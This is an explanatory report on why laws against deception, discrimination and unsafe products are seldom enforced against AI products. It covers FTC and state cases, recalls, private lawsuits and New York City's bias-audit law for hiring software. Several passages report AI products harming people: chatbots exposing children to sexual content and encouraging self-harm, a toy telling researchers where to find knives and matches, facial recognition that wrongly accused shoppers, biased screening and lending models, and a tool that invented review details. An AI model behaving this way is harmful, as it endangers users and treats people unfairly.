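# Why existing laws go unenforced against AI products, and whether cheap audits would change that

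## Which existing laws cover AI products, and how are they enforced?

An AI product is a good or service that depends on a machine-learning model. Examples include chatbots, programs that rank job applicants, toys that hold conversations, and self-driving cars. Most of the laws that apply to these products predate them. Sellers may not mislead their customers, employers may not discriminate, and manufacturers may not sell dangerous goods. These duties generally apply whether a person, a simple formula or a neural network did the work.

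Many commentators nevertheless describe AI as more or less unregulated. Arnold and Musser (2023), in *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure*, contrasted this view with another, that plenty of AI law already exists but regulators lack the will and resources to enforce it. They saw some truth in the second view, but suspected that much of the problem was procedural: who may sue, who has to prove what, and what remedies a successful case brings.

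### Deception and unfairness: a chatbot with a false accuracy claim

In the US, the main federal provision against misleading claims about AI products is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the seller did not intend to mislead anyone. For example, a company could violate Section 5 by advertising a chatbot as right 98% of the time when the true figure is far lower.

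A firm that advertises its chatbot honestly could still, in principle, break the law, because the law also prohibits unfair practices. According to the FTC's memo on its own powers (FTC, 2025), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In a real case close to the chatbot example, Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of text. The FTC reported in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that testing had found the tool around 53% accurate on non-academic AI text. The agency alleged that the 98% claim was either false or misleading, or unsubstantiated, meaning that Workado lacked the evidence a firm must hold before it makes a factual claim about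 its product. The FTC can prove that a claim was unsubstantiated without establishing how accurate the detector really is.

States have their own consumer protection laws, which state attorneys general enforce independently of the FTC. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) notes that California, Oregon, New Jersey and Massachusetts have said they can use these laws against biased AI decisions as well as false advertising. The paper also points out a weakness in general consumer laws, which do not usually require a firm to audit its system or assess its effects beforehand, so enforcement may have to wait until someone has been harmed.

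### Discrimination: a program that screens CVs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it against private employers. Other federal statutes ban discrimination based on age or disability, and discrimination in housing and credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2023 that there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence" from the duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

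A CV screener can break Title VII in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of a protected trait, as when a screener lowers a score because the name on the CV is a woman's. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if there is no discriminatory motive. For example, a screener might mark down everyone with a two-year gap in employment and reject more women because more women take time out to raise children.

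The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress amended Title VII to provide for it in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, describes the resulting three-step test in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

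Agencies measure the disparity with selection rates. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the screener passes 500 of the men and 400 of the women. The rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = 40% ÷ 50% = 0.80

That is exactly the threshold set by the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of disparate impact. If the screener passed 390 women instead, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer would need to explain the disparity.

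The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the guidelines (EEOC, 2024) allow exceptions in both directions. If five of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.80, but rejecting one more woman lowers it to 0.60. Agencies may disregard a gap based on such small numbers. With 100,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Agencies may treat it as disparate impact if it also matters in practice.

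Another provision matters a good deal for CV screeners, which are usually one stage of several. If the whole hiring process shows no disparate impact, the guidelines' usual policy is that agencies will not act against a single stage of it. A screener with a poor ratio could escape attention because later interviews happened to even out the result. (That policy limits only the agencies. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not defeat the claim of a worker whom an earlier stage excluded.)

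In May 2023 the EEOC issued technical assistance, *Title VII and AI*, on how its guidelines on selection procedures may apply to AI selection tools. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel called those guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they push employers to make race-based decisions to keep their numbers balanced. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders replied that decades of Supreme Court decisions treat the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible.

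An opinion of this kind guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and the 1991 text is still law. The four-fifths rule is less secure because it comes from the guidelines, not the statute. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even without the guidelines, a worker could use an impact ratio as evidence in a Title VII suit.

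Discrimination law itself is also weak in some areas. Brennen and colleagues found that most states ban only intentional discrimination in insurance and do not stop insurers from using data that closely tracks a protected trait.

### Safety: a talking toy and a driverless car

Product-safety law deals with goods that injure people. Roughly, a product is defective when its design, manufacture or warnings leave it less safe than people may reasonably expect. The usual remedy is a recall, in which the maker must repair, replace or refund the product.

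US toy makers must have an accredited laboratory check their toys against federal standards before sale. Those standards mostly cover physical hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and toxic chemicals. A toy that gives a child dangerous advice could pass all of them, and the law is much less clear about when a toy's conversation counts as a defect. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards without waiting for approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a safety defect emerges. The repair for a driverless car may be a software update.

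The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes software medical devices by risk. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes requirements that range from registration and labelling at the low end to clinical studies and approval before sale at the high end. Arnold and Musser give the example of algorithms that look for lesions during endoscopy, on which the FDA imposed detailed testing and labelling conditions. When a device needs approval, its maker has to produce evidence before selling it. Most AI products need no such approval, so regulators usually have to discover a violation before they can act.

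### Who enforces these laws

Responsibility is scattered, more so in the US than elsewhere. The table lists the main public enforcers for the products above.

| Body of law | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | FTC; state attorneys general | National consumer authorities | Competition and Markets Authority; local trading standards offices |
| Anti-discrimination in hiring | EEOC; state civil rights agencies | National courts, with equality bodies that help victims | Equality and Human Rights Commission; employment tribunals |
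| Product safety | Consumer Product Safety Commission (toys); National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (cars); FDA (medical devices) | National market surveillance authorities; vehicle approval authorities | Office for Product Safety and Standards; trading standards; Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency |

EU and UK law use the term indirect discrimination for what US lawyers call disparate impact. An employer can justify a practice that has this effect by showing that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Neither the EU nor the UK has a statutory four-fifths rule. Both go further than US federal law on driverless cars, since the EU requires approval before sale and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation scheme.

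Private people's options vary just as much. A consumer cannot sue under the FTC Act but can usually sue under state consumer law. A US job applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before going to court. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 worker complaints a year, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). A British applicant goes to an employment tribunal. People injured by a defective product can generally sue its maker. A revised EU directive expressly counts software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

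### Developer and deployer

Many AI products involve at least two firms, a developer that builds the system and a deployer that uses it on people. An employer that screens CVs with AI has often bought the tool from a software company, which may have built it on another company's language model.

How much it matters that someone else built the model depends on the law. Deception cases are simple because the firm that made the claim answers for it. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, quotes the FTC's allegation that Workado "did not create, train, or fine tune" the model in its detector, which someone else had trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. This did not protect Workado, which had advertised the 98% accuracy figure itself and had never tested the tool on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted.

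In hiring, Title VII duties fall first on the employer, who may know little about how the screening tool works. The vendor knows more but has a weaker legal connection to the applicant. Software vendors have also traditionally used contracts to limit their liability, though the AI Now Institute said in 2024 that this might be changing.

Under product liability law, an injured person can sue every firm in the supply chain and leave the court to divide the damages among them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models make this harder. The maker of a component is normally liable only if the component itself is defective or if the maker had a substantial part in building it into the final product. That rule works for a brake pad, which remains a separate part after it is fitted to a car. When a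 deployer fine-tunes a language model (trains it further for a particular job), the original component no longer exists separately, so a court has to work out who changed what and which change led to the harm. The developer can also say, often truthfully, that it could not have foreseen this use. The EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem by treating a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's duties. Wang and colleagues expect cases involving general-purpose models to be slower and more expensive, but they do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility.

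### From violation to remedy

Enforcing any of these laws against a firm takes a sequence of steps, called the enforcement chain, and a case can fail at any of them. Someone must detect the violation, attribute it to a firm, and prove it to the standard the law requires. An agency or a private claimant must decide to act, and a court or agency must then impose a remedy.

Detection was fairly easy with Workado: the claim was public, and anyone could feed text into the detector and count the errors. A rejected job applicant is much worse placed. She sees her own rejection and nothing about the other 1,999 applicants, and may not know that software was involved. Agencies can compel what she cannot. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which obliges a firm to hand over documents, give testimony or answer written questions. But it has to pick a firm to investigate first. (Later sections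 take up what a test must prove in court and how often agencies have brought such cases.)

Even when the FTC has "reason to believe" that a firm is breaking the law or has broken it, the agency can choose whether to issue a complaint. If the firm settles, the agency publishes the proposed order for 30 days of comment before deciding whether to make it final. If the firm contests the complaint, the case goes to an administrative law judge, then on appeal to the commissioners, and possibly to a federal court of appeals.

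The remedy may be mild. Workado's final order bars it from making unsupported claims about its detectors and requires it to keep its evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The published terms include no fine. This is normal for a first violation of Section 5, because the FTC can generally obtain civil penalties only when a firm breaks an existing order or a specific rule, or knowingly does what the agency has already held unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. To win money for consumers after an administrative case, the FTC must go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed an easier way to obtain refunds. Other enforcers have stronger powers from the outset. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can itself fine a firm up to 10% of its global turnover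 for breaking consumer law.

### When compliance pays

Economists usually model the effect of all this with a simple condition. A firm that cares only about profit complies when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > cost of complying

A violation leads to a penalty only if all five enforcement steps succeed, so multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the chance of a penalty. If each step had a 50% chance of success, about 3% of violations would lead to a penalty.

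This invented example reduces the enforcement chain to two steps, detecting a violation and acting on it, where acting means carrying the case through to a penalty. A firm faces a $10 million penalty if an agency does both, and complying would cost $250,000.

| Violations detected | Detected violations acted on | Expected penalty | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | $4,000 | No |
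| 50% | 2% | $100,000 | No |
| 100% | 2% | $200,000 | No |
| 2% | 20% | $40,000 | No |
| 50% | 20% | $1,000,000 | Yes |

The firm complies once the share of violations detected, multiplied by the share of detected violations the agency acts on, exceeds 2.5%, which is the compliance cost divided by the penalty. If the agency acts on only one detected violation in fifty, raising detection from 2% to 50% makes the expected penalty 25 times larger, but the firm still does better by breaking the law. Even perfect detection would not make it comply at that rate. Acting on every detected violation would not be enough either if the agency still detects only 2% of them. At 50% detection, the agency has to act on more than one detected violation in twenty.

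Real firms don't behave exactly as this example assumes. They misjudge their chances and worry about their reputations, and a published test result might drive away customers or bring private lawsuits even if no agency acts. A cheap test could also lower the cost of complying by showing a firm what it needs to fix. The penalty is the least realistic number in the example. The fine for a first deception case under Section 5 would normally be zero. The firm would instead have to worry about the investigation, the notice to its customers, and penalties for any later breach of the resulting order, which in Workado's case generally lasts 20 years.

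## How often have these laws been enforced against AI products?

The FTC has the most visible record of using existing law against companies that sell or use AI. From the start of 2023 to May 2026, it brought at least eighteen consumer-protection cases involving AI. Sixteen were based on a company's statements and only two on what an AI product did. The agency has since withdrawn its order in one of those two.

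### The September 2024 sweep

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, which sold online shops, claiming that AI tools would help run them at a large profit. The FTC alleged that the profits rarely appeared, and that consumers had lost at least $25 million to Ascend and more than $15.9 million to FBA Machine. Another was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and had hired no lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

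Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that the tool made up specific details its users had never supplied. Anyone who posted such a review would almost certainly be posting something false, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The commissioners split 3–2 on this case, but voted 5–0 for each of the other four. The agency set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

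The law firm Arnold & Porter considered the other four cases routine deceptive-marketing work (*FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses*, 2024). That seems right, especially for the online shops, where the FTC could compare what customers had earned with what the sellers had promised, without testing any software.

The size of the sweep depends on which cases are counted. Only four cases were new in September, because the FTC had already sued FBA Machine in June. Four months later, in a list of its work on AI, the FTC (2025) included six cases in the sweep. The additional case was Automators, another online-shop scheme, which the September announcement had described as an earlier case.

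### Why the totals disagree

In *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper counted thirteen AI-washing cases since 2024. It treated three complaints from May 2026, against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, as a single case, the thirteenth. The firms had sold an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations near smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service didn't listen to anything and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers.

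In *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, Atleson (2025), a former FTC lawyer who led one of these cases, had already counted "at least 13" in August 2025. His count starts a year earlier, in 2023, and includes false claims about "other automated tools" as well as AI. The two totals match only because his definition is broader and the count above runs later.

The highest figures are for 2025 alone. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, wrote that the FTC started more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025. Global Law Experts, a legal directory, gave "at least a dozen" in its press release *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases in 2025* (2026). Neither source lists the cases, and the figure is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's count of thirteen. At least six AI-washing cases date from 2024 (FBA Machine, DoNotPay, Ascend, Ecommerce Empire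 Builders, Evolv and IntelliVision), and the Cox case dates from 2026. If DLA Piper's count includes all of these, at most six are left for 2025.

Four or five new cases in 2025 is a better estimate than a "dozen". Lawyers name accessiBe, Click Profit, Workado and Air AI, plus Cleo AI on a generous definition. The "dozen" may include settlements of older cases, several of which the FTC completed that year, or it may be Atleson's running total, mistaken for an annual one.

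The Cleo AI case shows how broadly enforcement against AI products can be defined. Cleo offers cash advances and uses an AI risk model to decide how much each customer can get. According to Kim, a consumer-protection lawyer at Covington, the FTC alleged that Cleo misled people about how much they would get and how soon, and Cleo agreed to pay $17 million. The allegations would be much the same if a clerk had set the amounts. The FTC's own AI listing is broader still, with 236 entries that include press releases, inquiries and requests for comment as well as cases.

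### What the company said and what the product did

Putting together the cases that the FTC and these lawyers name produces the following list.

| What the FTC's case mainly rested on | Cases since 2023 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of income from AI tools | Automators, FBA Machine, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, Click Profit, Air AI | 6 |
| Claims about what an AI product does | CRI Genetics, NGL Labs, DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado, Cox Media | 8 |
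| Other claims, with AI in the background | Career Step, Cleo AI | 2 |
| What an AI product did | Rite Aid, Rytr | 2 |

The list leaves out privacy cases, such as those against Ring and Edmodo, in which the FTC stopped companies from training AI models on data they had obtained unlawfully. Some of the cases involved more than one legal theory. The FTC's case against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app, covered both the company's claim that its AI filtered out cyberbullying and its allegedly unfair marketing of the app to children.

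The eight cases about product claims are closer to cases about behaviour than they appear in the table, because showing that an accuracy claim is false requires finding out how accurate the product is. But the violation is still the claim. If Workado had sold the same detector without advertising an accuracy figure, the detector would have been just as unreliable, but the FTC would have had a much weaker case. The Cox case didn't depend on how any AI behaved, because according to the FTC there was no listening tool to test.

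The Rite Aid case is the clearest example of the FTC acting on what an AI system did to people. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system led staff to accuse innocent people, including children, and that most of those wrongly accused were people of colour. Rite Aid hadn't built the technology or promised shoppers that it was accurate, but the FTC argued that using it without reasonable safeguards was unfair. In December 2023, the company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition.

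Few similar cases have followed. DiResta (2026) writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI system's wrong answers would not, by themselves, necessarily violate Section 5. A company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often its system makes mistakes.

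The judgments against sellers of business opportunities were also much larger than the payments in cases about product claims. The FTC obtained judgments of more than $20 million against Click Profit's founders, $18 million against Air AI and $15.7 million against FBA Machine, although it suspended part of the last because the defendants couldn't pay. In the product-claim cases, accessiBe paid $1 million, the three "Active Listening" firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and Workado paid nothing. Sellers of business opportunities often break specific FTC rules, which give the agency an easier route to refunds. The Cox complaints, as DLA Piper points out, alleged only violations of the FTC Act, so those refunds depended heavily on the firms' willingness to settle.

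The FTC doesn't bring many cases about anything, so by its own standards, eighteen AI cases in a little over three years does not amount to neglect. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports 175 enforcement actions over unwanted or deceptive telemarketing calls, a problem that prompted more than 2.6 million complaints in the 2025 fiscal year alone. That is about eight actions a year since the national Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003, compared with about five a year for AI. The AI cases are unusual in how rarely they concern the product's behaviour.

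The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, has also focused on statements about AI. According to Fleischaker, its AI-washing cases began in 2024 with investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI.

### State attorneys general

In September 2024, Texas reached the first well-known state settlement over generative AI, with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' notes at four large Texas hospital systems. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that the model adds to a summary. The state alleged that this figure was misleading. According to the anonymous tracker State of AI, the settlement included no fine but imposed five years of monitoring and required the company to tell its Texas customers more about the product. Pieces disputed the attorney general's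 description of the deal.

A severe error in a clinical summary could hurt a patient, but Texas brought the case under its deceptive trade practices law and challenged the advertised error rate. The state did not have to show that a summary had harmed anyone.

State activity has grown since then, though published counts overstate the growth. The law firm Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counts nine state AI actions in 2024, fourteen in 2025 and twelve in the first four months of 2026, but it includes published guidance and statements of priorities. Of the twelve in early 2026, seven were guidance or similar announcements, one was a letter to Congress from 42 attorneys general, and only four targeted a company. Troutman recorded no settlement in those four. Of all 36 state AI actions since 2020, it tagged thirteen as involving unfair or deceptive AI practices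 and four as involving algorithmic bias.

The newest cases focus more on how the products behave. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose users hold conversations with AI characters, alleging that its chatbots had exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. The state also accused the company of presenting the service as safe, so even this case did not rely on the chatbots' conduct alone. Patel's *The AI Enforcement Paradox* describes a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general demanded chatbot safety measures from 13 AI companies by 16 January. Such a letter imposes no remedy, but it is a warning that dozens of possible plaintiffs are watching.

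Benesch, another law firm, concluded in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) that state attorneys general were now leading AI enforcement in the US, ahead of federal regulators. That fits the chatbot cases, but the FTC has still completed more deceptive advertising cases than the states have.

### Discrimination cases

The EEOC's best-known AI case barely involved AI, because the software followed an explicit age rule. The tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the case, which covered more than 200 applicants. If a trained model had instead learned a preference for younger people from past hiring decisions, the second application might still have exposed that preference,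 but the EEOC would have had a harder time showing what caused it.

Two other agencies have looked more closely at how an algorithm behaves. In 2022 the Justice Department alleged that Meta's advertising system used traits such as race and sex to decide which users saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to replace part of the system and paid a civil penalty of about $115,000, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had failed to test it for disparate impact.

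The Earnest case shows that discrimination law is sometimes enforced against AI. The state used an old consumer-protection law and a fair-lending law, relied on disparate impact, and obtained both money and changes to how the company manages its models. But such cases are rare, and none of these three required an agency to prove at trial that a trained model had discriminated.

### Recalls and other product-safety action

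Product-safety agencies have a quite different record because they look directly at what a product does. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software twice in 2024, after crashes with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole. In May 2025 it recalled the software on about 1,200 vehicles because of collisions with gates and chains. It issued another recall that December, after its cars drove past stopped school buses, and more in 2026.

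Waymo filed these recalls itself, and a recall doesn't mean that a company broke the law. But the agency had opened investigations before several of them and could have ordered a recall if Waymo had refused. The recalls also addressed the faulty behaviour, which an order about advertising would not have done.

Medical software has a similar record. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised and linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls. The recalls often came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Some recalls may have had little to do with the AI component, so the figure is better evidence that the recall system operates than that 6% of medical AI is unsafe.

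In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had told the group's researchers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics with them. The maker, FoloToy, stopped selling the bear, then put it back on sale after conducting its own safety review. The testing clearly led FoloToy to act, but through bad publicity rather than a recall order from the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

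### Actions in Europe

European authorities have brought a similar mix of cases. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, arguing that it hadn't warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case without a fine after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

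Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective way to keep children out. European regulators often use data protection law where US regulators would use consumer law, which is one reason counts of AI cases in Europe and the US aren't comparable.

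A Dutch case dealt most directly with a system's behaviour. In February 2025, after a complaint by campaigners, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's advertising algorithm indirectly discriminated by sex because it showed advertisements for some jobs mostly to women and others mostly to men. The institute's rulings are not binding, and this one carried no penalty.

### Private lawsuits

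Individuals sue over AI far more often than governments do. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) covers 559 US federal court opinions in which AI played a part in the dispute. Of these, 217 were about the use of AI in the litigation itself, such as court filings written with a chatbot's help. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the remaining 342, and government bodies in 21.

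These figures count judicial opinions, so a case that settles early may not appear and a long one may appear several times. The researchers also searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which misses opinions that use only the word "algorithm". Even so, a sevenfold difference is too big to dismiss as a product of the method.

Many of the private cases follow the FTC's pattern. The researchers classed 86 opinions as consumer protection, a group that includes shareholder complaints about exaggerated AI claims and objections to automated phone calls. Only 22 concerned discrimination or similar unfairness.

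One of those 22, *Mobley v. Workday*, could matter more than most cases brought by agencies. A job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminates against people over 40 and on other grounds. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, which could make a software vendor directly liable for discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory but did not bring its own case against Workday.

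Families have taken the lead on harm from chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, more than a year before Kentucky's case. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability claims, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in August 2025. Such suits can bring out internal documents and win compensation, but when they settle, there is no ruling on what makes a chatbot defective, and the terms may stay private.

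Private suits also depend on someone knowing they were harmed and getting past procedural obstacles. Yu and Hutson found that defendants often rely on arbitration clauses, challenge the plaintiff's standing to sue, or invoke Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A court can accept any of these defences without considering whether the AI system caused harm.

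### Few cases or few violations?

We can't judge much about the strength of enforcement from the number of cases unless we also know the number of violations. Suppose that US companies sell 10,000 AI products. If 1% of them break consumer law, eighteen FTC cases would reach 18% of the 100 violators. If 20% break it, the same eighteen cases would reach fewer than 1% of the 2,000 violators. The profit-seeking firm in the earlier example complied once more than 2.5% of violations led to a penalty, so it would obey the law if the violation rate were 1% and break it if the rate were 20%.

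Nobody seems to have measured the true rate by checking a representative sample of AI products against the law, so the available evidence is indirect. Yu and Hutson compared their court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for about 15% of the incidents but less than 5% of the opinions. Excluding opinions about AI in litigation raises the second figure to only about 6%.

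Yu and Hutson suggest that this is partly because plaintiffs often have to prove discriminatory intent. That is true of constitutional claims, but Title VII also allows claims based on disparate impact. The difficulty of finding out what a screening system did to other applicants seems at least as important. Another explanation is that the database relies largely on news reports, and journalists may be especially interested in biased algorithms. The incidents it records aren't necessarily violations, either.

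Official audits provide somewhat better evidence for hiring software. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several developers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The developers had agreed to the audits, so they may have been more careful than average. However, a recommendation can concern poor practice that isn't a violation. The audits suggest that problems are common among these tools, but they don't show how many employers are breaking discrimination law.

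Case counts leave out some enforcement. Agencies often close investigations without announcing them, and a company may fix its product after receiving a demand for documents. A recall or published order can also change the behaviour of competitors that never hear from a regulator.

"Unenforced" is therefore too strong a word for driverless cars and medical software, where companies must report certain failures and recalls are fairly routine. It is also wrong for the more brazen AI money-making schemes, even if the FTC catches only some of them. It fits much better where an AI system makes decisions about people who can't see how it treated anyone else. In hiring, the public record contains one EEOC settlement over an explicit age rule and a handful of private suits, and the number of violations is unknown. New York City tried to expose some of those violations by requiring employers to publish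 bias audits of their hiring software.

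## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has been responsible for enforcing it since 5 July 2023. An employer that screens applicants with certain software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Few employers have posted anything, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

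### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP wrote two drafts of its rules defining that phrase before adopting a final version in 2023. The civil-liberties group NYCLU (2023) warned that the proposed rules would "stymie the law's mandate".

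Under the final rule, a tool meets the test if the employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

Suppose an employer chooses between finalists using a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each. But if each counts for a third, the law doesn't cover the same software, even if it's biased, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule the other two.

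The law also covers early screening, so an employer that used the score alone to decide whom to interview would need an audit. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't need an audit to use the same software to search a database of CVs or invite people to apply.

### What the auditor calculates

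The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity among the top scorers. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 480 ÷ 520, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 70 ÷ 130, or 0.54. An auditor could also report the second ratio, but the rule doesn't require it.

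Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the sample audit in DCWP's rule, the only ratio below 0.80 is for Native American women, at 0.79. They are just 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so a real auditor could omit them. Omitting them is statistically reasonable, since one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but it means the smallest groups may never appear in a published audit.

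The auditor can't have helped develop or distribute the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, although one of them normally pays for the audit. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### Posting, notices and penalties

The employer must post the results on its website, or link to them, before using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand, but a general notice on its careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

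The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so fines for using an unaudited tool for a year could reach about $547,500. Missing notices count separately and could raise the total.

No audit result, however bad, violates Local Law 144. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it might be violating Title VII or the city's human rights law. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The software vendor has no duties under the law.

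### What 155 students found

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested how many audits and notices a determined job seeker could find (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of organisations that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. The list also included leading internship providers and employers from the team's pilot study.

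The researchers trained 155 students, who spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether anything had been missed.

| Employers | Number checked | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
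| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

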